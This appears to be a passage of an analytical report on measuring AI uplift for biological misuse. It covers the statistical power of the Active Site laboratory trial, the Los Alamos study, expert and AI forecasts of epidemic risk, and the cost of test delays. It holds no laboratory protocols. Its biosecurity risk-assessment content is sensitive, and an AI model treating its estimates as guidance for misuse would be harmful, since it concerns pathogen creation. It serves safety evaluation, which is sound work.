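Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also looked at how far everyone got. They divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps. For every step except the last one in cloning, the share of people who completed it was higher in the AI group. Using a statistical model of this progress, they estimated the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

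The count of 21 steps out of 22 is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four. A few capable people can therefore put their group ahead at several steps in a row. The estimates for whole tasks are a better guide to the strength of the evidence.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a single model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. Under the model, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

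The same statistical model estimates a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, although the AI group did slightly worse on it. The estimate is higher than the raw result because the model also uses results from the tasks where AI seemed to help. This is sensible if AI helps about equally with every task, but cloning may be an exception. The AI models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and materials for it, and nobody could complete the core sequence without cloning.

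### Why the null result is weak evidence

The organisers expected a large effect and fairly common successes, but few participants in either group succeeded. The rise they assumed would have multiplied the odds of success by about 2.9. With so few successes, Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had 73% power to detect even a tripling of the odds. Its power to detect a doubling was the 36% mentioned earlier, so it would have missed a real effect of that size nearly two times in three. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, and Active Site says that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

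How large would a trial need to be? In the internet-only group, 5 people succeeded and 71 failed, so the odds of success were 5/71, or 0.070. Doubling the odds gives 0.141, which corresponds to a success rate of 12.3%. The usual approximation for the number of people in each group is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²,

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the success rates without and with AI. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, *z*₁ is 1.645, and for 90% power, *z*₂ is 1.282. This gives

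*n* = 8.56 × 0.170 / 0.00333 ≈ 440.

A trial with 90% power would need about 880 people in total, almost six times as many as took part. It would need about 470 per group if the results were analyzed with Fisher's exact test, which is stricter than this approximation. At the Active Site trial's average cost per participant, 880 people would cost about $11M, though some of the original costs wouldn't grow with the number of people.

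The trial was more informative about large absolute gains. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 9.9 percentage points lower with AI to 6.9 points higher, so it excludes the 10-point gain that Righetti uses as a warning level.

We can compare the two cases by calculating how probable the actual counts were under each hypothesis, using the base rate that fits that hypothesis best. The counts are about 2.4 times as probable if AI has no effect as they are if it doubles the odds, and nearly 40 times as probable as they are if it adds 10 points. A 5% prior would therefore fall to 2.1% for a doubling and to about 0.14% for a 10-point gain. In the earlier worked example, a developer could drop its safeguards when the probability of danger fell below 1.25%, so the trial could have justified dropping them if the danger were a 10-point gain, but not if it were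 a doubling.

This assumes that the trial matches the threat, which it does only roughly. The Active Site trial was shorter than the one Righetti had in mind, used an easier virus and gave the control group no AI. It also provides no direct evidence about models released since.

### Cheaper ways to get a clearer answer

The easiest way to reduce the sample size is to measure something that happens more often. The next table shows how many people a trial needs to detect a doubling of the odds, calculated with the same formula.

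| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,610 |
| 6.6% | 12.3% | 440 |
| 20% | 33% | 180 |
| 50% | 67% | 150 |

An even better option is to record how far each person gets instead of only whether they finish. If participants spread evenly over six stages and AI doubles the odds of getting past each one, a trial could detect the effect with about 110 people per group. The Active Site trial would have had nearly 80% power on such a measure, compared with 36% on its main outcome.

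Early progress may not lead to final success. In cloning, more of the AI group completed each of the earlier steps, but slightly fewer finished. Organisers also have to choose intermediate milestones carefully. The Active Site trial had a registered milestone for each task, but in virus production 14 people in the AI group met the final standard and only 10 reached the milestone. The two standards measured different things, so people could meet the final one without reaching the milestone.

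A larger pilot would have revealed the low completion rate earlier. The organisers' assumption about cell culture was almost exactly right for the internet-only group, but they overestimated the group's success at cloning and virus production more than threefold. If 30 people had tried the core sequence without AI for the full eight weeks, the expected number of successes would have been five or six under the organisers' assumptions, but about two at the true rate. A pilot of that size would have given only a rough estimate, but enough to prompt the organisers to review the plan.

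Longer trials could also help, as Hong and colleagues suggest. If extra time raised the base rate from 6.6% to 20%, the number of people needed would fall by almost 60%. However, each person would spend longer in the laboratory, so total laboratory time would fall only if participants reached the 20% rate within about 19 weeks.

Organisers could also account better for differences between participants. If success on the three core tasks had been independent, only about 1.2% of the internet-only group would have completed all of them. In fact, 6.6% did, so people who succeeded at one task tended to succeed at the others. Scores on a reasoning test also predicted success at cell culture about as strongly as access to AI did. Testing participants beforehand and balancing the groups by ability would remove some of this variation at little cost. The Active Site trial balanced its groups only by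 morning and afternoon session, and gave the reasoning test at the end.

Testing several models at once also saves money. Three separate trials of the size calculated above would need about 2,600 people, while one trial with three AI groups and a shared control group would need about 1,750. Righetti, writing for METR (2026), proposes about two laboratory trials a year, each covering several models, and also suggests a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models come out.

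### Description and statistical power

A small study at Los Alamos National Laboratory led its researchers to question whether uplift trials should aim for statistical power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes ten employees with no laboratory experience who tried a routine three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. All could use the internet, and half could also use OpenAI's o1.

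On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. The researchers had chosen a final chemical test as their measure of success, and it confirmed the intended product for three people with AI and two without. Even the largest of these differences would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the study can't show how many would have succeeded alone.

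The researchers learned more by watching participants use the models. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could process images and speak, its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment did not have. Participants found the voice and video distracting and went back to text. The o1 model made fewer such mistakes, but its long answers slowed people down. Based on these observations, the researchers suggest that developers could reduce misuse by having models refuse to give detailed instructions for operating laboratory equipment, although this would also affect legitimate beginners.

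They conclude that people and circumstances vary too much for a formal test of whether uplift occurred. They recommend that a study instead record the number and type of mistakes at each stage, and how people use the model when something goes wrong. They also recommend dividing the work into independent segments, so that someone who fails the first can still attempt the second. They add that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer from these studies.

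That last claim is hard to accept, because a developer with a capability threshold eventually has to decide whether its model has crossed it, and a list of observed mistakes won't give the probability that it has. The researchers' rule for choosing a sample size is also weak. They suggest setting the size of the AI group at about one divided by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure, so a 1% chance means 100 people. A group that size has a 63% chance of including at least one example of something that happens 1% of the time, but this would still not show whether the same thing happens without AI.

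*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* puts much more weight on formal testing. Its 33 guidelines include registering plans in advance, calculating the sample size and reporting any departure from the plan. Researchers who have to change a measure during the study should report the results under both the old and new versions, which would apply to Active Site's new pass mark for virus production. The guidelines also include interviews, screen recordings and chat logs, which allow the kind of observation that the Los Alamos researchers want.

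The guidelines set a significance level of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, ten times stricter than usual, because false positives in a young field can set bad precedents. With a two-sided test at that level, a trial would need about 850 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial of Active Site's size would have only about a 6% chance.

This is a reasonable standard for establishing a scientific fact, but a poor one for deciding whether a model is safe. A stricter significance level makes it easier to miss a dangerous model, which is the worse mistake, so a developer hoping to rule out danger should accept more false alarms. For example, testing at a one-sided level of 30% would give a trial of Active Site's size about a 76% chance of detecting a true doubling. The guidelines also mention equivalence tests, which are more useful for ruling out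 danger because they check whether the data exclude an effect larger than a chosen size. The guidelines acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following their framework improves research.

The two approaches work well together. Active Site kept chat logs and laboratory notebooks alongside its blinded results. Rodriguez and colleagues later used the logs and notebooks to show that model errors, as well as a lack of hands-on skill, had held novices back, and that newer models might therefore give more uplift. Pass-or-fail results alone couldn't have supported that conclusion.

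### How realistic the trial was

The trial was easier than a real attack in several ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, while an attacker would have to obtain both without attracting attention. The organisers also supplied some of the inputs for later tasks, so nobody had to carry their own product through the whole process. According to Active Site, the harmless virus is generally considered simpler to make than influenza.

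These simplifications probably raised the success rate in both groups, but they didn't necessarily exaggerate uplift. AI might help people plan a project, find equipment or connect the separate stages, which the trial didn't measure. So the 6% completion rate may be higher than an untrained attacker could achieve, while the difference between the groups may still be smaller than the uplift AI would give that attacker.

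Other features made the trial harder than real life. Participants had eight weeks, couldn't study the tasks outside their sessions, and couldn't ask anyone for advice. A determined attacker might spend a year on the project and use a plausible cover story when emailing an expert for advice.

Many participants may not have got the most out of the models. They sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, even though a photograph could help a model diagnose a problem. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, and those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

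Better training might therefore increase uplift, but the trial gives only limited support for this. People who used AI more or uploaded more images were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. This comparison is imperfect, though, because people who are struggling may ask more questions. A future trial could test the effect of training by randomly assigning some of the AI group to more intensive training.

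The trial also raises doubts about how much inexperience protects us. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, October 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity specialists may rely too much on attackers lacking them. The trial's cell culture results support this argument. Cell culture depends on sterile technique and judging cells by eye, which people usually learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it without one. But very few people completed all three core tasks, so a novice who can learn one technique may still fail at a sequence of them.

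Some attackers might avoid doing the bench work themselves. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes a novice who designs an experiment with AI and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. Large gains on computer-based tasks would then matter much more, and the physical difficulties that Active Site observed would largely disappear. The commentary calls for a controlled trial of the whole process, which would also have to test whether the laboratory's checks stopped the order.

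### Novices and experts

Some biosecurity researchers think that novice trials study the wrong people. People with training can ask precise questions and recognise bad advice, and they already know how to handle the equipment. As models improve, they should benefit before novices do. A developer that waits for novices to succeed might therefore strengthen its safeguards too late.

The usual reply is that there are far more novices than experts. Righetti's central estimates support both sides. People with biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk, but only about an eighth of the increase in the AI scenario. One reason is that they already have a fair chance of making a virus without AI, so AI can raise their chance much less than a STEM graduate's. Expert trials are therefore more useful as an early warning, and novice trials for judging how large the danger could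 become.

Laboratory trials with experts would also help to explain the novice results. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices gained little partly because they couldn't tell when a model was wrong. If so, people with a year or two of training might gain more from the same models. If they didn't, the novices' small gains would more likely be due to the models themselves.

Expert trials are harder to run than novice trials, and not only because experts' time costs more. Novices are fairly similar to each other, but experts vary widely. A postdoctoral researcher with three years of experience and a professor with twenty may differ more from each other than either would with and without AI. Random assignment still works, but this variation makes the effect of AI harder to detect. Experts may also succeed even without AI, in which case the trial would need to measure speed or set an original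 problem.

One solution is a crossover trial, in which each expert does one task with AI and a similar task without it, and is compared with themselves rather than with other people. Half start with AI and half without. If the correlation between a person's two results is 0.7, an illustrative figure, a crossover trial needs only 15% as many people as a trial with separate groups. Detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations with 90% power and a one-sided 5% test would then take about 32 experts instead of 214.

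The saving depends on finding two tasks of equal difficulty, and on people not carrying over what they learn from the first to the second. If an expert uses AI for the first task, and its advice also helps them do the second without AI, the trial will understate uplift. Varying the order of the tasks balances the effects of practice but doesn't remove this problem. Choosing tasks that need similar skills but different knowledge would help.

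In its post, METR calls for pilots of expert trials to begin now, so that researchers can improve the methods before they need the results. Active Site has said it wants to repeat its trial and that the method could be extended to PhD students. But as of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models, or one that measures how much AI helps experts with laboratory work.

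## Expert forecasts

Even a perfect laboratory trial would show only how much AI helps people make a virus, not how many people would try, how many of them the police would stop, or how many people would die. Developers have to use judgement to estimate these numbers. Expert forecasts collect judgements from many people in a form that others can check.

A developer can treat a forecast as evidence about the risk itself, or use forecasts to translate a test result into risk by asking specialists how likely an epidemic would be if a model reached a certain score. Righetti's risk model depends on judgements of this sort.

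### How researchers collect a forecast

A survey's results depend on who is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters in 2025 for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The specialists included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, think-tank researchers and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. More than half of the specialists had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The institute chose the superforecasters for their results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. People who attend such workshops probably worry about AI biological risk more than other biologists do, which is a good reason to ask outsiders too.

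Questions have to be precise enough that everyone would later agree on the answer. The institute asked for the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked conditional questions, such as how that probability would change if a test in early 2026 showed that AI had a particular ability.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a small workshop on cyberattacks that followed a common procedure. The researchers told experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI, then showed them five hacking challenges of increasing difficulty from a benchmark called Cybench. For each challenge, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest one its AI model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes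 to read the material and write down an estimate, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise it. The discussion was meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts did not have to agree.

The experts thought the models of the time raised the group's chance to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to 40–65%. The workshop took two hours and the fee was $200 a person, so it cost very little. But only seven of the 20 people invited answered every question, the organisers excluded two experts who had misread what they were asked, and the others disagreed widely. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* applies a similar procedure to risk models with tens of quantities, each estimated at five levels of AI ability. Each expert has to make at least a hundred estimates, so the experts answer in their own time over a longer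 period.

Researchers usually take the median of the answers, so that a few extreme ones can't distort the result. This can be a drawback when the extreme answers matter. Suppose five equally credible people put an annual risk at 0.005%, 0.05%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.3%, but the mean, which matters for expected loss, is about 2.3%.

Once the outcome is known, researchers can score each forecast. A simple rule is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes the true chance is *q* can expect a score of

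(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting what they really believe.

### The 2025 survey of specialists

The institute's memo, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, says respondents considered 13 possible AI abilities. The table gives the specialists' median answer for two of them.

| Assumption | Annual risk of an epidemic |
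|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The last row describes a scenario in which AI companies keep their models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks (prompts that get round refusals), and DNA suppliers have to screen their customers and orders. Specialists thought these measures together would remove about 90% of the added risk. A single developer acting alone would reduce the risk by less.

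The specialists' answers are somewhat inconsistent. They thought AI that enables half of all non-experts to make a live virus (1.25%) was slightly less dangerous than AI that does well on a written test (1.5%), even though making a virus is much closer to an attack. The difference could easily be chance, but one would expect the figure for making a virus to be far higher.

The median respondent thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, months after the survey, and found that it already matched them. If the specialists' beliefs changed as their conditional answers implied, their estimate of the risk should then have risen to about 1.5%.

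The institute's next survey suggests it didn't. Parry and colleagues questioned 77 people about the Active Site trial after o3 passed the test, and their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the two surveys had different respondents, and some in the second may not have heard about o3. The second survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised the median.

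One explanation is that a conditional forecast reflects everything else the condition implies. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win the next election. The answer may be yes only because a bad economy helps the opposition win. Similarly, someone who expected AI to match the virologists in the 2030s would take a match by early 2026 as a sign that AI in general was advancing very fast, and would raise their estimate for that reason too. The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% therefore doesn't measure how much danger comes from the skill VCT tests. To measure that, a developer would have to ask respondents to hold other AI progress fixed.

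### Predictions of the Active Site trial

The survey by Parry and colleagues is unusual because researchers could soon check its main predictions. Respondents estimated how many novices in each group would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents (median) | 12% | 27% |
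| Organisers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The other 30 respondents were biosecurity specialists, and their medians were between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Virologists may have done worst because people who learned a technique years ago tend to forget how hard it was.

The ranking of the three groups is uncertain. The virologists' higher forecasts for people with AI could be due to chance (*P* = 0.065), and the differences between superforecasters and specialists were further from statistical significance. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the respondents, the order of the groups stayed the same in just over 75% of the samples.

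The trial's results are also imprecise. Five of the 76 people in the internet-only group succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 15%, so the respondents' overall median forecast of 12% is compatible with the data. The interval for the AI group is about 1% to 13%, which excludes even the superforecasters' forecast of 16%. The respondents were therefore most clearly wrong about how much AI would help.

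They still came closer than the organisers, which suggests that a survey of forecasters would be a cheap way to discover that a planned trial is too small. Active Site contacted the institute in August 2025, when the trial was almost over. If it had asked the superforecasters before choosing the size of the trial, their medians of 8% and 16% would have implied about 280 people per group for 90% power, instead of the 75 or so that it planned for.

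### How much the trial changed people's minds

When 65 of the respondents answered again, knowing the results, their median estimate of the outbreak risk in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it.

This survey is the most direct measurement available of how a laboratory trial changes informed opinion. If the 35 people who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 170 surveys. So the fall is probably real, but far from universal. The median change in individual estimates was zero, even though the group's median estimate fell by a third.

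The trial may not fully explain the change in forecasts. Respondents also saw one another's forecasts before answering again, and three months of other news had passed. Nobody resurveyed a comparison group that hadn't seen the results. A footnote gives the full sample's original median as 0.2%, while the main text gives 0.3%, so the choice of which respondents to count may affect the median as much as the trial did.

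One reason for the small shift is that the trial was weak evidence. It had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, so a null result should have cut the odds people gave to an effect of that size by only about a third. The median risk forecast fell by the same proportion, but this is partly a coincidence, since the risk of an outbreak depends on much more than novices' skills.

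The answers to hypothetical questions help to show how much more. Respondents imagined a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models.

| Success rate with AI in the imagined trial | Median annual risk of an outbreak |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

The 25% row assumes that 5% of the internet-only group succeed, so AI makes success five times as likely, but the risk only slightly more than doubles. The three medians roughly fit a fixed risk of 0.2% plus 0.02 percentage points for each percentage point of novices who succeed. If so, novices account for only a third of the risk when 5% of them succeed. The survey's definition also included sources that the trial didn't study, such as trained biologists, states and laboratory accidents, and these would account for the other two-thirds. Proof that no novice could succeed would then reduce the estimate only to 0.2%. Parry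 and colleagues similarly found that respondents' forecasts of whether novices could produce a virus fell by much more than their forecasts of an outbreak.

Respondents also had to make predictions about 2028 from a trial of mid-2025 models. After seeing the results, they still expected progress, but only a little. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, given the evidence from Rodriguez and colleagues that newer models give better advice.

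In the first survey, the median respondent expected 27% of the AI group to succeed and put the risk at 0.3%. When asked to imagine that 25% succeeded, the median respondent put the risk at 0.7%. As with the virology test, people gave a higher risk for an imagined result than their ordinary forecasts implied. A real trial would probably change opinions less than such answers suggest.

Whether a shift of this size matters depends on the decision. With Righetti's averages of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic and $8.75M per life, the expected cost is about $66B a year at an annual risk of 0.3% and about $44B at 0.2%. Safeguards that cost $1B are worthwhile if they avert at least 1.5% of the risk in the first case, or 2.3% in the second. The new median would therefore change the decision only for a developer that thought its safeguards averted a share between those two. A shift to 0.7% would lower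 the break-even point to about 0.65%, but this would matter mainly to a developer that had thought its safeguards almost useless.

### Opposite errors about benchmarks and laboratories

Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would match the virologists on VCT and overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. They have long underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 specialists and superforecasters predicted events up to the end of the century. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the 38 questions whose answers are now known. On four measures of AI progress, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical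 Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, but it has since solved one.

Superforecasters did worst on AI benchmarks and best on the laboratory trial. They may have understood laboratory work better than the virologists did, but a simpler explanation is that they tend to expect little change. That expectation is usually accurate, and individual forecasters in the tournament couldn't beat a rule that predicted no change at all. Expecting little change works well when a new tool makes little difference, but not when progress is fast, as it has been on benchmarks. One laboratory trial can't show whether superforecasters have any insight into uplift beyond this tendency.

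The two errors are compatible because a model's knowledge can grow much faster than novices' ability to use it. Many people seem to have assumed that high scores would soon lead to success in the laboratory.

A developer should therefore plan to reach benchmark thresholds earlier than forecasters predict, but be suspicious of any assumed jump from a benchmark score to laboratory uplift. The evidence for the first adjustment is much stronger, since it comes from many benchmarks over several years, while the evidence for the second comes from one trial that could have missed a moderate effect. The forecast of 7% for a 2026 repeat of that trial could also turn out to be too low, as forecasts of benchmark scores have been.

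### Forecasts by AI models

Alexander says a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI model can answer at once for very little money. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy on its benchmark of real-world questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. It has planned a new round with human forecasters.

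The Forecasting Research Institute now publishes the median forecasts of four leading AI models for several catastrophic risks, including human-caused epidemics. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that the models can answer far more questions than people would tolerate, and can update their answers as AI improves. When the models were asked to assume AI progress at the upper end of their own expectations, their forecasts of the risk of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

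A developer could use the same method to ask how dozens of possible test results would change the risk of an epidemic. But in tests about a year ago, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions like these than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI models had improved since then but were still worse than the best superforecasters.

### Forecasts that no outcome can score

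Scoring forecasts against outcomes works for elections, benchmark results and laboratory trials, but hardly at all for rare catastrophes. If the annual risk of an epidemic stayed constant, it would take about 2,300 years without an epidemic to favour an estimate of 0.2% over one of 0.3% by ten to one, and about 190 years to favour 0.3% over 1.5% by the same ratio. AI changes the risk long before then, so there is never enough evidence to separate the estimates this way.

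In the institute's 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views about long-term risks, so it is little help in deciding whose risk estimates to trust. The survey on the Active Site trial had a similar result. The 15 people who predicted the trial best gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, against 0.3% for all 77 respondents. That difference is tiny compared with the spread among respondents. A quarter of them gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more, at least 200 times as much.

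Researchers can also use *reciprocal scoring*, in which a forecaster earns more by matching the typical answer of another group. This gives forecasters a reason to think carefully even if nobody will ever learn the truth. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment that used questions with known answers. People scored this way were clearly more accurate than people who received no score, and almost as accurate as those scored against the truth.

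This shows that the method makes people try harder, but it can't correct a mistake that everyone shares, and it penalises someone who has good reason to disagree. The 2022 tournament also asked participants to predict each other's answers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the superforecasters who were most accurate at this put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the least accurate. Among specialists the figures were 1.1% and 32%. People with the lower estimates may have understood both sides of the argument better. But someone with an unusual view may also be bad at guessing what others think, whether or not the view is correct.

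Agreement among forecasters is weak evidence that they are right. Their estimates of outbreak risk were much closer together in the second survey about the Active Site trial than in the first. Seeing the trial's results gave them good reason to converge, but seeing each other's answers could have had the same effect without making anyone more accurate.

A forecast that can't be scored can still show which assumptions matter. Another trial might settle a disagreement between two specialists if they expect different results, but not if they expect the same result and disagree about what it would mean. Surveying specialists about both the likely result and its meaning can therefore help a developer choose which test to pay for, even if the estimates of total risk are unreliable.

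Researchers can also break the chain between a test and an epidemic into steps, and ask forecasters about the ones that will be settled within a year or two. For example, when asked about a repeat of the Active Site trial, half of the respondents put the AI group's success rate in 2026 at between 6% and 7.5%. That range shows how far their best guesses differed, and it is much narrower than the uncertainty in the trial. If the true rate were 7%, a trial of the same size would still land outside that range about four times in five by chance. A result of 4% or 8% would therefore be weak evidence about the forecasters' accuracy. A result of 20% would show that they had badly underestimated AI's help in the laboratory, and would be a strong reason to distrust their estimates of the later steps, which nobody can check.

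## Delay, and decisions made before results arrive

The Active Site trial began in June 2025 and its results came out in February 2026. By then, the companies whose models it tested had released newer ones. A developer can't use a result that arrives after the decision is made, so a test's value depends on how long it takes as well as on its error rates. Little has been published on this trade-off between speed and accuracy for AI, but researchers have calculated it for chemicals, where regulators also choose between quick, rough tests and slow, precise ones.

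### Cost per correct decision

Price, Hubbell and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty*, report that a full set of toxicity tests for one pesticide can cost $8M to $16M, and that testing and assessment can take eight years or more. They propose comparing tests by their cost per correct decision. A decision is correct if the regulator would have made the same one with perfect knowledge of the chemical's toxicity. The formula is

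cost per correct decision = discounted cost of the test / discounted years of correct decisions.

The bottom line adds up the probability of a correct decision in each year after the result arrives, until the end of a fixed period. Discounting, here at 3% a year, gives later years less weight.

In one illustration, a test costs $5M, takes ten years and leads to the correct decision 90% of the time. Over a 20-year period, it informs decisions only in the last ten years. After discounting, those ten years count as 5.88 years of correct decisions, at $0.85M per year. Shortening the test to two years would cut that figure to about $0.42M, while a ten-year test that was always right would cut it only to $0.76M.

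Price and colleagues then simulated a programme that tests many chemicals on a fixed budget. The table shows the factor by which the average cost per correct decision fell when they improved one feature of the test fivefold. The regulator decides only whether a risk is above a target in the simple decision, and also chooses between three levels of control in the complex one.

| Fivefold cut in | Simple decision | Complex decision |
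|---|---|---|
| Cost of the test | 5.0 times lower | 5.0 times lower |
| Duration | 14 times lower | 14 times lower |
| Uncertainty | 1.1 times lower | 1.6 times lower |

The result for duration depends heavily on the period chosen. It is 3.4-fold over 20 years but 49-fold over 11 years, because a ten-year test is then useful only in the last year. The table gives an average.

Uncertainty mattered little because most of the simulated chemicals were clearly safe or dangerous, so even a rough test gave the right answer. For the chemical that benefited most, a more precise test cut the cost of a complex decision 4.6-fold, almost as much as a cheaper test did. AI developers more often face cases where precision helps, because they don't need a precise test for an obviously harmless model and usually have several levels of safeguards to choose from.

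Cost per correct decision also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If Test A and Test B from the earlier worked example had the same price and speed, Test B would look like better value by this measure, although it misses too many dangerous models to be of any use to the developer in that example. Price and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't distinguish too much regulation from too little. It suits an agency that has to screen thousands of chemicals without an estimate of the harm from each, but a developer deciding about one possibly dangerous model also needs to weigh the harm.

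### A five-day study against a two-year study

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has made that fuller calculation to compare two ways of finding a safe daily dose for an untested chemical. The EPA assumed that the traditional way, a two-year rodent study followed by a long assessment, would take eight years in total. The new way, a five-day study that measures changes in the rodents' gene activity, takes about six months including the assessment.

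Hagiwara's *Case Study Results* gives the figures for a chemical with medium exposure. They cover 20 years and assume a regulator who weighs the cost of illness against the cost of controls.

| | Five-day study | Two-year study |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the result came at once | $133B | $143B |
| Cost of delay | $12B | $169B |
| Net value | $121B | −$26B |

Perfect information would be worth $154B, so the quick study provides 86% of that value and the slow one 93%. The slow study's greater accuracy is worth $10B, but about five extra months of delay would cancel that gain. Hagiwara's return-on-investment figures imply that the tests cost roughly $0.2M and $4M, too little to matter much in the comparison.

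EPA's *Value of Information Case Study on the Human Health and Economic Trade-offs* (2023), a draft for outside review, compares a faster test with a slower one in 306 scenarios. For a regulator who weighs costs and benefits, the faster test was better in 81% of scenarios, and neither test was worth waiting for in the other 19%. A regulator who acts only when a risk exceeds a target needed no test in 9% of scenarios, and the faster test was better in 89% to 99% of the rest, depending on the measure of value.

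Two exceptions arose when Hagiwara changed the assumed cost of an illness, which was $10,000 a year in the central scenario. When he reduced it to $1,000, the slow study became worth waiting for. When he raised it to $110,000, even the fast study had a negative value, because the regulator would have done better to impose controls immediately.

The negative values seem to come from what the regulator does while waiting for a result, because the regulator can always ignore the result. The EPA Board of Scientific Counselors, in *Responses to Charge Questions*, explains that the EPA compared each test with an immediate 78% cut in everyone's exposure. A regulator who orders a test, however, leaves exposure unchanged until the result arrives. Most of the cost of delay therefore comes from doing nothing in the meantime, which a regulator could avoid with temporary controls.

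The board reviewed the draft in July 2023 and supported its general conclusion, but objected to several assumptions:

- Half of the eight years is for reviewing the data after the animal study, and the EPA could probably shorten this. The board asked for a calculation with six years.
- The 20-year period is arbitrary.
- Few chemicals have no earlier data at all, and even rough data would reduce the value of a new test.
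- The EPA left out intermediate options, such as a 90-day study.
- The costs of controls came from air pollution rules, although the tests concern chemicals that people swallow.

Reducing the cost of delay in proportion suggests a net value of about $16B for a six-year process, still far below the $121B for the faster test. The board also warned against using the results to abandon traditional studies in other situations. The EPA published its final report in July 2024, according to its *Value of Information (VOI) Panel*, and still says the faster test was better in most scenarios.

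The faster test was usually the better choice because it was almost as good as the slower one and people were exposed to the chemical until the results arrived. Waiting can also leave people exposed to risk from AI, but the faster test may not be nearly as good as the slower one. In the worked example, Test A provides only 28% of the value of perfect information, while Test C provides 74%. A developer facing this choice should be willing to wait longer for the better test than the EPA would.

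### How long a result stays useful

A late result about a chemical can still be useful because its toxicity will be the same in 20 years, but AI developers replace their models much sooner than that. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, version 5.1 twelve weeks later and version 5.2 ten weeks after that. Righetti says in his post for METR that companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running.

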